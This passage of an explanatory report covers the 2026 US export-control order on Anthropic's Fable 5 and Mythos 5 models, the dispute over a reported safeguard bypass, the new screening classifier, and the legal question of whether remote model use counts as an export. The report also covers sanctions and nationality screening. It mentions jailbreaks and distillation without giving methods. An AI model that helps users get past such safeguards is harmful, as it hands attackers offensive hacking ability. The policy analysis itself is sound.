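Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic brought Fable back worldwide the next day, after the public had been without it for about two and a half weeks. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is striking because the president's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary review of new models.

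In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it worked with the government on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. As a result, Fable now rejects more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Tom's Hardware noted in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* that a filter tuned to one known technique does nothing about techniques that nobody has found yet.

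Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to any future model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It promised to tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and to provide computing power for government testing. *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, treats these commitments as conditions of Fable's return. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

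On 30 June, Anthropic said that a set of American organizations in Glasswing had regained access to Mythos 5, and that the company was still coordinating with the government to extend access to the program's other members, in the US and abroad. Foreign members therefore did not automatically regain access when the license requirement ended.

At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next company come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies had now seen that BIS can restrict a model's distribution if they don't come forward.

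### How serious the flaw was

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president, made most of the administration's public case. He said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the report as an isolated problem, and that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the model or pause access. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable's release.

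On 12 June, Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It added that thousands of hours of testing before launch, some of it by the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had not produced a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

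Anthropic's 30 June account acknowledged that in one case Fable had also written code showing how someone could exploit a flaw, which the company's first statement hadn't mentioned. But when the company tested other models, many weaker ones found the same flaws as Fable, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

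Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models and reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, either of which could have objected. Moussouris signed the open letter, so she wasn't neutral either, but she had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in it. She thought the researchers had found flaws by asking the sort of questions that ordinary defenders ask. On this evidence, the reported bypass gave an attacker little or nothing that a public model didn't already offer.

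Officials could reply that the bypass was a warning. Fable's safeguards were all that separated the public from Mythos-level hacking ability, and someone had got past part of them within days of release. Anthropic tested only what this bypass exposed, and a better one might later expose more. The company concedes that it probably can't make any model fully resistant to bypasses, and relies on several layers of protection to keep successful attempts narrow, expensive and easy to spot.

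The disagreement is therefore about whether any bypass of a powerful model justifies withdrawing it, or only one that gives attackers something new. Anthropic pointed out that no developer could release anything under the first standard. The second requires an agreed way to measure harm, which did not exist in June. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The bypass Amazon found would presumably score low on the first criterion.

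Kessler told the House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce. According to Anthropic, researchers from that center tested Fable's original and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

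## Whether using a model over the internet counts as an export

Lutnick's letter required a license to export two models that customers had only ever used remotely. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as stretching export law to cover "mere usage". Whether the law reaches that far matters to every trusted access program with foreign members, because these programs work by remote access. If remote use is an export, the Commerce Department can demand a license for any foreign member it chooses; otherwise, it needs a new statute or a different kind of rule.

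### What the regulations control

The EAR apply to "items", meaning goods, software and technology. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, nearly everything located in the United States or made there is "subject to the EAR". But an exporter needs a license only if another rule requires one because of what the item is, where it is going or who will use it. Anything subject to the EAR but not on BIS's list of sensitive items is classified as EAR99. An is-informed letter can also cover unlisted items, but only their export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country.

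The answer depends partly on the definition of "technology". The text reproduced in *Technology Definitions*, from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA), defines it as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for related work such as repair. A note lists forms the information can take, including blueprints, formulae and "models". Mayer Brown observes that the word has been there since at least 1996, so it presumably means engineering models rather than AI models.

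The other is "release", which happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. A deemed export is a release of this kind inside the United States.

Rozenshtein separates three things that a control on an AI model might cover: the weights, particular outputs that are dangerous in themselves, and any access to the running model. The definitions fit each of them very differently.

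### Weights and the AI Diffusion Rule

Model weights are the easiest case. Sending them abroad is a transmission out of the country, and giving a foreign employee in San Francisco access to them is probably a release of technology. A control on weights affects Anthropic staff who are neither U.S. citizens nor permanent residents, but not ordinary customers, who never get the weights.

The US government has controlled weights once, briefly, under the AI Diffusion Rule, which also limited sales of advanced chips. BIS issued the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), BIS added a new entry to its control list, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The entry excluded models whose weights were public and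 any closed model less powerful than the best public one. Sending listed weights anywhere in the world required a license.

Companies based in 18 places could avoid the license if they stored the weights under set security conditions. These were Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Applications on behalf of companies based elsewhere faced a presumption of denial. Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO and the European Union, were not on the list.

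The rule covered where model weights were stored and who could rent computing power to train new models. It didn't cover a customer in Warsaw typing questions to a finished model in Virginia, because that customer was neither storing weights nor training a model. Even BIS's most ambitious attempt to control AI left ordinary remote use alone, which makes the June letter a bigger step than it looks. Mayer Brown writes that the letter would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

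Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that month. Sources differ on how. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, states that BIS rescinded the rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports an announcement that Commerce would rescind it, and Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. All three could be right if Commerce announced a repeal and stopped enforcement without finishing the paperwork. The difference has some practical importance because officials could revive an unenforced rule much faster than they could write a new one. Either way, Commerce had no working list entry covering Anthropic's weights in June 2026.

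### Why remote use had not counted

BIS has answered questions about cloud computing in three published letters, called advisory opinions. In January 2009, it told a company that providing computing capacity over the internet is a service outside the EAR, because the provider isn't "shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS also concluded that the provider doesn't have to ask about customers' nationality and isn't the exporter if a customer takes the results of a computation abroad.

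The 2011 opinion dealt with foreign staff who maintain a cloud company's servers. BIS decided that their work isn't a deemed export of the customers' data to them, according to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*. But the employer may need a license if the same staff can see other controlled technology, which is roughly the position of Anthropic's foreign engineers with respect to model weights.

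The third opinion covers the situation closest to how people use Claude. A company asked about an online store whose customers run software on the store's servers without downloading it. BIS answered in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that "there is no export of software", and applied this even to foreign government users of certain encryption software. But BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context" and didn't explain when.

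Cloud companies built their export compliance on these letters. In 2023, when the bureau was considering limits on remote access to advanced chips, BSA, a trade association for software makers, reminded it of them. BSA said the historical position was that a cloud service involves no export. Export control experts made the same point about Anthropic to Reuters, in a report Dawn published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

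But the opinions aren't binding law. The regulations warn exporters not to rely on them as rulings on whether an item is subject to the EAR, and the 2009 letter adds that different facts could change its conclusion. The company in that letter ran customers' own programs on their own data and couldn't see what they were doing, whereas an AI developer screens requests and its model supplies much of the knowledge in the answers.

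A 2016 rule is better evidence because BIS adopted it formally. BIS (2016) set the present definitions of technology, export and release, and its explanations, as quoted in the *Harvard Law Review* essay, define a release quite narrowly. "Merely seeing an item briefly" isn't necessarily a release, and neither is "theoretical or potential access". A release has to reveal something, and a person using Fable sees an answer but not the weights, the network design or the source code.

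The essay also argues that a model's answer shouldn't count as a release of the model just because someone could reconstruct the model by studying its answers. It draws an analogy to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into object code, which a computer runs. Letting a foreign person in the United States have source code is a deemed export, but BIS expressly left object code out of the definition, even though a skilled engineer can often work back from it to something like the source, slowly and imperfectly.

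This argument is good for foreigners inside the United States but weaker for people abroad, because the exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports. Sending object code out of the country is still an export. For a user in Toronto, the critics have to rely on the simpler point that nobody sends the model anywhere.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Many members of Congress also thought the law didn't cover remote use. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Its sponsor, the New York Republican Mike Lawler, told the House that export controls as written "do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, said more cautiously that the laws "do not explicitly cover" it (Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026)).

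The speakers were mostly thinking of Chinese companies that rent American chips in data centers outside China. Bill Huizenga of Michigan said of the bill, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." But the text covers more than chips and China. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item through a network, from somewhere other than where the item is, if the commerce secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. One cosponsor told the House that the definition was limited to people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The bill as passed contains no such limit, so the definition would also include Canadians.

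The Senate hasn't acted on the House bill. David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* lists as referred to the Senate Banking Committee. The House bill went to the same committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* recorded no later step as of August 2026.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Congress thought BIS needed more authority, and Rozenshtein makes a similar point. But the bill is not very strong evidence that BIS lacks that authority now. Courts tend to give little weight to what a later Congress believed about an earlier statute, and only one chamber has passed this bill. Lawmakers also sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt, and Amo's wording suggests doubt about BIS's authority more than a settled gap in it.

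If it became law, the bill would give Commerce most of the authority it claimed in June. Commerce would have to keep two congressional committees informed of planned regulations on remote access, but wouldn't need their approval. The rule would be clearer for foreign defenders, but their access would be no more secure than before.

### The government's best case

Lutnick's letter used the regulations' ordinary vocabulary, covering "sending or taking" the models out of the country and their "release" to foreign persons. Read literally, with the definitions above, this might not have covered customers at all, and Anthropic could have argued that it was free to keep serving them. But it would have risked criminal penalties on a reading that Commerce evidently rejected. When Lutnick eased the order on 26 June, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to "export" Mythos 5 to listed organizations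 (Axios), although those organizations only use it remotely. His withdrawal four days later, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, kept the terms "export" and "deemed export", so Commerce lifted the control without giving up the theory that remote use can be an export.

The government's most promising argument for that theory is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein suggests they may be, since the EAR cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and those items include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Mythos explains to a user in another country how to build such a tool, that information has crossed the border and the user has seen it. The sentence about technology in the 2014 opinion helps this argument, because BIS never promised that everything a cloud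 service sends back is free of control.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that the letter didn't work this way. Lutnick named two models, not a class of outputs, and didn't identify the controlled items that the outputs would help to build. BIS also doesn't count potential access as a release, and an output that the model hasn't yet produced is only potential access. The outputs argument could support a license requirement for certain kinds of answer. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

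Distillation could give Commerce another argument for treating remote use as an export. In distillation, someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a second model on the answers, which transfers part of the first model's ability without its weights. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, do this to its models. Commerce could argue that if enough answers amount to a copy, then access to the answers is access to the technology. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026), a government relations strategist, mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it. Hoefer notes that the report rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the matter with it.

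Distillation is a real problem, but it takes many queries, and one engineer's question about one program reveals almost nothing about the model. Limiting query volume or banning suspicious accounts would address it more directly than a rule about nationality. The object-code exclusion also counts against this argument, at least for users in the United States.

Commerce might also try to apply its rules on passwords and software keys. Knowingly handing over a password that will release controlled software without authorization requires the same permission as exporting the software. Since December 2024, a license key that lets a customer use a program has had the same classification as the program. An Anthropic account key somewhat resembles both. But the password rule covers information that gives access to encrypted technology or software in readable form, and a customer's key doesn't unlock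 the model's weights. Under the software key rule, a key needs an export license only if the program does.

The any-use theory could also exempt Fable from the EAR. If letting people put questions to Fable releases it, Anthropic had released it to anyone who wanted an account, and the EAR exempt software that its owner has published. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this a plausible defense for Anthropic. The defense is not certain to succeed, since the public could use Fable but never had a copy to pass on, and it would not cover Mythos 5, which only a small group had access to.

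Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first, section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to a Reuters report in Dawn, an export control expert said that Commerce had never used this power. The power suits a fast-moving technology better than most export law does. Officials can also reasonably answer the complaint that they skipped the usual rulemaking, since an interim control is meant to come before a permanent one.

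Section 4817 also requires the President to run a regular interagency process, with the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, to identify the technologies it covers (PolicyRisk, *Title 50, §4817*). The four House members who wrote to Lutnick in June asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice steps before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo). Kessler testified in July that is-informed letters don't need the sign-off that license applications do, but that doesn't settle whether Commerce can use section 4817 on a technology that no interagency process has identified. Even if it can, the section gives power over exports but doesn't make remote use of a model an export.

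### A rule about named countries and a worldwide ban

The second authority Lutnick cited was section 744.22 of the EAR, which BIS introduced in 2021 to keep American items from foreign military intelligence services. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* bars exporters from knowingly supplying military intelligence uses in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, among other places. Lutnick's letter relied on the risk that someone would divert the models to such services.

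Diversion rules can reach friendly countries because a chip sold there to a seemingly legitimate buyer may end up somewhere else. BIS sometimes controls the first sale to prevent this. Remote access makes diversion even easier, since a Russian officer could have an acquaintance in Toronto open an account and forward the answers. Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality, so the government could argue that no narrower restriction would have worked. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' offensive abilities give the finding of risk a factual basis.

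But this reasoning doesn't depend on nationality. An acquaintance in Ohio could forward the answers just as easily, yet the letter didn't cover Americans. It did cover a Canadian water engineer and Anthropic's own British researchers in San Francisco, without any suggestion that they were working for one of the named services. The exemption of 26 June, which readmitted the foreign staff of approved American organizations, fits poorly with a concern about nationality. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown writes that a worldwide requirement on these grounds, for every foreign person regardless of country or use, has no precedent.

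Commerce had a narrower tool that didn't depend on the meaning of "export". Section 744.6 of the EAR prohibits Americans from giving any support to certain military-intelligence users (BIS). The section can cover a service outside the EAR if the provider knows what the service is for, according to the 2009 opinion, which discussed an earlier version aimed at missiles and at chemical and biological weapons. Commerce could have used the section to warn Anthropic against serving any customer the department believed to be a front for Chinese military intelligence, but not to cut off an ordinary foreign customer such as a hospital in Lyon.

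As the law is now written, a control on model weights has a solid legal basis, a control on certain outputs is arguable, and a control on all foreign use is hard to defend in court, though no court has had to rule on these questions.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only company that sued over the order was Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer mentioned above that makes litigation software. It told the court that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and that the model was integral to building and running its product (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). It argued that Commerce had exceeded the 2018 act, and also that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which a separate statute on emergency economic powers protects. That protection was originally meant to keep presidents from using embargoes to block books and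 films. The argument would have mattered most if the government had turned to emergency powers to defend the order, and it would have raised a free speech question that the export regulations mostly avoid.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that the dispute was about whether an agency can "shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic negotiated instead of challenging the order in court, and the law firm HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may find negotiation quicker and more effective than litigation.

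That is probably sound advice for a developer, which wants its product back on sale and will have to deal with the regulator again. But if developers follow it, the legal question may stay open for a long time. The order lasted 18 days, and few courts could decide a new point of export law in that time. If Commerce sends another letter and the recipient again complies and bargains, the weakness of the legal theory will do little to help the foreign customers who lose access in the meantime.

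### One prompt from Toronto and from Texas

A Canadian citizen who works for an electricity company in Toronto might give a Mythos-class model, running on computers in Virginia, the source code of a device that controls circuit breakers and ask it to find a flaw and write a program that demonstrates the flaw. A month later, while on assignment at the company's Houston office, she might send the same prompt.

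| Theory | Prompt from Toronto | Prompt from Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Control on weights | No export | No deemed export |
| Control on particular outputs | Export to Canada if the answer contains controlled technology or software | Deemed export to Canada if the answer contains controlled technology or source code |
| Control on any use, as in the June letter | Export, license needed | Deemed export to Canada, license needed |
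| BIS advisory opinions | No export of software, and no duty to ask her nationality | The same |
| Remote Access Security Act, if enacted | Commerce could require a license | Commerce could require a license, since she isn't where the computers are |

The content of her prompt matters only under the outputs theory. If the model repeats a flaw that a security researcher has already published, the answer is public information and falls outside the EAR. If it writes a working attack program, the case for control is much stronger, because she can read the program's source code. Whether she needs a license would then depend on what the program is and on how BIS treats Canada for items of that kind. Anthropic would have to work this out for each answer before she saw it, which no provider could do by hand for millions of users.

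The location of the computers could also matter. If a cloud company ran the model in Montreal to serve Canadian customers, copying the weights there would clearly be an export. Her prompt from Toronto would still reveal nothing about the weights, but under the any-use theory it might count as a transfer within Canada, which also required a license under the June letter.

Her own status matters for the Houston prompt under the outputs theory, the any-use theory and the Remote Access Security Act, but not under a control on weights or the BIS opinions. If she became a US permanent resident while in Houston, she would no longer be a foreign person, and the same prompt would need no license.

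## Screening users by nationality, ownership and sanctions lists

When the June order arrived, Anthropic had no record of whether a Canadian customer in Houston had become a permanent resident. A provider usually knows a customer's payment details, network address and perhaps employer, which it collects for billing and to prevent fraud. None of these shows immigration status.

### What each check catches and misses

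| Check | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Billing country | Where the payment card or account comes from | Where the user is, and the user's citizenship |
| Network address | Roughly where the connection comes from | Users who route their traffic through another country; foreign citizens in the US |
| Company ownership | Who owns the customer | The citizenship of its staff; control without a majority stake |
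| Sanctions lists | Whether a name matches a listed party | Nearly every foreign person, since few are listed |
| Photo identity document | Whether people are who they say they are | Often citizenship; colleagues who share the account |
| Proof of citizenship or residency | Whether someone is a US person | Where that person is, and who else sees the answers |

Location checks often go wrong with travelers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* says that customers may have trouble logging in while abroad, and that some still get an error message after returning home. OpenAI also blocks customers whose payment method is from an unsupported country. A person in Moscow could get past both checks with a friend's German bank card and a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere. US sanctions on Russia explicitly allow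 American companies to sell VPN services there.

Identity documents are harder to get around, but most providers don't use them to check nationality. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists a passport, a national identity card or a driver's license as acceptable ID. A Texas driver's license doesn't normally show whether its holder is a citizen. An Indian passport proves Indian citizenship, but its holder may be a permanent resident of the United States, and so not a foreign person under export law. When an organization verifies itself, only its representative shows an ID.

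### Illustration: a 99 percent accurate check on 100 million users

Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 100 million users, of whom 40 million are US persons and 60 million are foreign persons, and that its check classifies each user correctly 99 percent of the time. The check would misclassify a million people, locking out 400,000 who were entitled to use the model and admitting 600,000 who weren't. Under an order like the one in June, each of those 600,000 admissions would be a possible violation.

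A search for sanctioned people produces mostly false flags because so few people are on the lists. If 10,000 of the 100 million are on a list, the same check catches 9,900, misses 100, and wrongly flags 999,900 others. Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, so staff would have to review about a million accounts to find the 9,900.

In a trusted access program with 5,000 users, the same 1% error rate produces 50 mistakes, which reviewers can settle by phone. Anthropic could probably have screened the small number of people using Mythos 5 in a few days. It could not have screened Fable's public users in that time, and on 12 June it had hours at most.

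### How US sanctions apply to AI services

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs most American sanctions. It keeps lists of blocked people and organizations and restricts certain kinds of business with whole countries.

A search for listed names isn't enough under the half-ownership rule, because OFAC adds together the stakes of all blocked owners. If two blocked people each own 25 percent of a company, the company is blocked, even if OFAC sanctioned them under different programs (OFAC, 2014). A blocked person who runs a company but owns less than half of it doesn't trigger the rule.

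The law firm Jenner & Block concludes from three enforcement cases that the rule is only "a first line of inquiry". OFAC has also considered who controls a property in practice and whether someone holds it on a blocked person's behalf. In one case, it found that the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov still had an interest in property he didn't formally own, partly because his representatives kept taking part in decisions about it. A provider that checks company registers is unlikely to notice such an arrangement.

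OFAC's restrictions on services to Russia come closest to a ban on AI. Since 12 September 2024, the *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* has prohibited Americans from supplying anyone located in Russia with IT consultancy or design. It also prohibits cloud services and technical support for enterprise management software (for managing customers or supply chains, for example) and for design and manufacturing software.

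A general chatbot belongs to neither family, and OFAC (2024) says in its guidance on the ban that Russian companies may still subscribe to other cloud software, such as a system for health records. A security model is harder to classify, because OFAC defines IT consultancy to include advice on systems security and design to include writing code for an application. A model that reviews a Russian company's network and writes patches for it does something close to both. OFAC's examples describe firms and engineers hired to do such work, and none mentions AI.

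The Russian ban depends on the customer's location, not its owner. An American company may provide cloud software to a Russian firm's subsidiary in another country if the subsidiary has its own office, staff and business there and doesn't pass the service on to its parent. The sale is illegal if the parent's employees in Russia will use the software.

Providers also have to consider whom their customers serve. OFAC's guidance on Iran (2024) allows a cloud company that carries out due diligence to rely on a general license, a standing permission that anyone may use, when its non-Iranian customers serve people in Iran. OFAC can withdraw such permissions. Its *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) lists several that it suspended indefinitely in August, including one for educational activities in third countries.

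One limit on these powers is the Berman Amendment, which protects "informational materials" and which Legion LegalTech invoked in its lawsuit. It applies to most OFAC sanctions, because they rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Harvard Law Review essay says Fable and its answers arguably qualify. But it also describes OFAC's exemption as one for preexisting materials, which weakens the argument, since a model writes each answer after the customer asks. A published catalog of known flaws would clearly fit the exemption, while an audit of one company's private code would fit it poorly. The exemption does not protect against a Commerce order, because the export regulations rest on a different statute that lacks it.

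### The developers' own country and ownership rules

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of the places they serve. Neither OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* nor Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Syria, Belarus or Venezuela. OpenAI's list is longer and includes Ethiopia, Libya, Myanmar, Sudan and Yemen, none of which was on Anthropic's list as of April 2026. A power company in Addis Ababa could therefore hope to join OpenAI's program but not Anthropic's, for reasons unrelated to its security.

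These lists don't match any one law. Both include Cambodia, for example, although the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited in June names it. Anthropic says it excludes regions because of legal, regulatory and security risks, and it has some freedom in how it weighs them.

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its regional restrictions to cover ownership as well as location. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organizations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the organization operates. Anthropic argued that countries such as China can legally compel their companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad can't easily refuse. It also feared that subsidiaries would use its models to train competing ones. According to The Decoder, Anthropic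 was the first major American AI company to make such a change.

Anthropic's ownership rule is broader than OFAC's in that the parent need not be on a sanctions list, but slightly narrower in that it requires more than 50% ownership, while OFAC's starts at 50%. Anthropic could still exclude a joint venture split equally with a Chinese company, because its rule also covers ownership structures that give an unsupported jurisdiction control. Read literally, the rule would also exclude the Kenyan subsidiary of an Ethiopian bank, though Anthropic probably didn't intend that.

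Customers do some of the screening. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbids them to give access to anyone excluded by US sanctions or export law, and requires them to cooperate when Anthropic asks for information to verify their identity. European customers sign with an Irish company under Irish law, but their contracts also include the clause on US export rules and sanctions. Anthropic normally gives 30 days' notice before ending a contract, but it may end one immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service.

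In November 2026, Commerce adopted its own ownership test for one kind of remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a license requirement now applies to advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule controls chips according to their use, so it doesn't depend on whether a remote customer receives an export. Data centers can apply it using corporate records, without checking passports.

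Another BIS ownership rule, the Affiliates Rule of September 2025, would extend the restrictions on certain listed companies to firms they own by half or more. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it on hold until 10 January 2027.

### Why a clean sanctions check doesn't settle the export question

Sanctions screening checks for particular parties and places, while the June order applied to foreigners, even those from friendly countries. The four invented customers below show that the result of one check is a poor guide to the results of the others.

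| Customer | Sanctions screening | License under the June order | Anthropic's ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese engineer on a work visa at an American power company in Houston | Passes | Needed | Passes |
| Ohio factory with American staff, wholly owned by an unlisted Chinese company | Passes | Not needed | Fails |
| Texas firm with American staff, exactly half-owned by a blocked Russian bank | Fails | Not needed | Depends on who controls it |
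| Serbian subsidiary of an unlisted Russian manufacturer | Passes if it keeps the service from its parent | Needed | Fails |

A provider would have needed to check both sanctions lists and citizenship. Even perfect sanctions screening would have let it serve the Portuguese engineer in violation of the order, and checking only citizenship would have satisfied the order in Texas but let it deal illegally with a blocked company.

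### Illustration: a partner with 400 security staff

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an American company in a trusted access program has 400 security staff, including 60 foreign persons. Of these, 45 work in Texas on visas and 15 work for a subsidiary in Kraków. Commerce then sends the developer a letter like the one of 12 June, but this time the developer can restrict individual accounts instead of shutting down the model.

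The company first has to find the 60. If five American citizens are on assignment in Kraków, they would also lose access, because the June order covered anyone in another country. That would leave 335 people with access.

Separating the two groups would disrupt far more than 15 percent of the work. If the company had assigned its staff at random to 50 teams of eight, about 36 teams (73 percent) would include at least one foreign person. An American on one of these teams might ask the model for an exploit and paste it into a shared channel. If the exploit contains controlled source code, showing it to a colleague on a visa could be a deemed export by the company, however the developer screens accounts.

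The company could apply for licenses. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, each application covers one foreign person and includes a resume, which officials assess for the risk of diversion. The company would need to file up to 60 applications and keep each person away from the controlled work while their application is pending. License exceptions cover some nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

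An exemption like the one of 26 June would be much quicker. But that one was for the partners' own employees, and it is unclear whether it covered contractors or people formally employed by a foreign subsidiary. Security teams use contractors heavily, and a contractor's company may have staff in several countries.

Software makes the boundary even harder to draw. An API key identifies an account but not who will read the model's output. A nightly script might send new code to the model and post the findings where all 400 people can see them. Some programs switch to the newest model automatically, so the company could have started using Fable on 9 June without anyone deciding to.

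### Sorting staff by citizenship

The company can't simply look up the 60 in its personnel files. American employers use Form I-9 to check that each new employee is allowed to work, but workers choose which documents to show, and these often don't reveal citizenship or immigration status.

Anti-discrimination law also limits how the company may ask. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that US persons include citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum. Employers should check the status only of people whose jobs require access to controlled items, tell them why, and keep the process and documents separate from Form I-9. Export rules contain no hiring requirements, so employers generally may not cite them as a reason to limit jobs to citizens. Covington (2024), another law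 firm, notes that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also restricts discrimination in hiring.

In April 2023, the Justice Department announced a $365,000 settlement with General Motors, which it accused of discriminating while trying to comply with export controls, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The company had demanded foreign passports from permanent residents, according to the National Law Review. The passports were unnecessary because permanent residents need no export license.

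An employer is in a safer position following a government order than guessing that one will come. The law allows distinctions by citizenship when another law, regulation or executive order requires them, so the company could cut off its 60 foreign staff while the order was in force. But no law requires a manager to reserve a program's limited places for Americans in case another order comes, and if the manager starts hiring only Americans for the team, the company risks the kind of claim that General Motors settled. The Justice Department's guidance covers hiring, firing and recruiting, so it's less clear how far the same law restricts assignments among existing staff.

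### What lawyers advised in June

Anthropic's shutdown had already cut off both models, so customers didn't have to find their foreign users that night. They did need to prepare for the models' return under restrictions, or for an order against another developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide from that month, recommended five steps:

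1. Find every tool that could call a frontier model, directly or through another product.
2. Establish whether foreign employees, contractors or affiliates can reach the model through business applications, coding tools or automated workflows.
3. Disable any connection to a controlled model, or send its requests to a different one.
4. Keep records of when access stopped and which model replaced it.
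5. Check whether an outside vendor could keep sending requests to the suspended model unless the company intervenes.

The firm also told companies to look beyond the models' names, because a program might reach Fable through an alias or a fallback setting that takes effect when its usual model is unavailable. Switching to another model could also cause problems. A bank, for example, may have promised its customers or regulators that it tests a model before using it.

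These steps mostly prepare a company to stop using a model quickly. To help companies keep using one, a Just Security article recommends technology control plans for AI developers. Defense contractors and chip makers have long used such plans to decide who may see controlled material. Staff with ordinary access would only have their status checked and their names screened against sanctions lists, while those who run hacking tests on unreleased models would also face questions about their travel and their financial and personal ties to certain countries. The few who could copy a model's weights would need the most rigorous vetting. Developers would also log what staff ask a model and what it answers, because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

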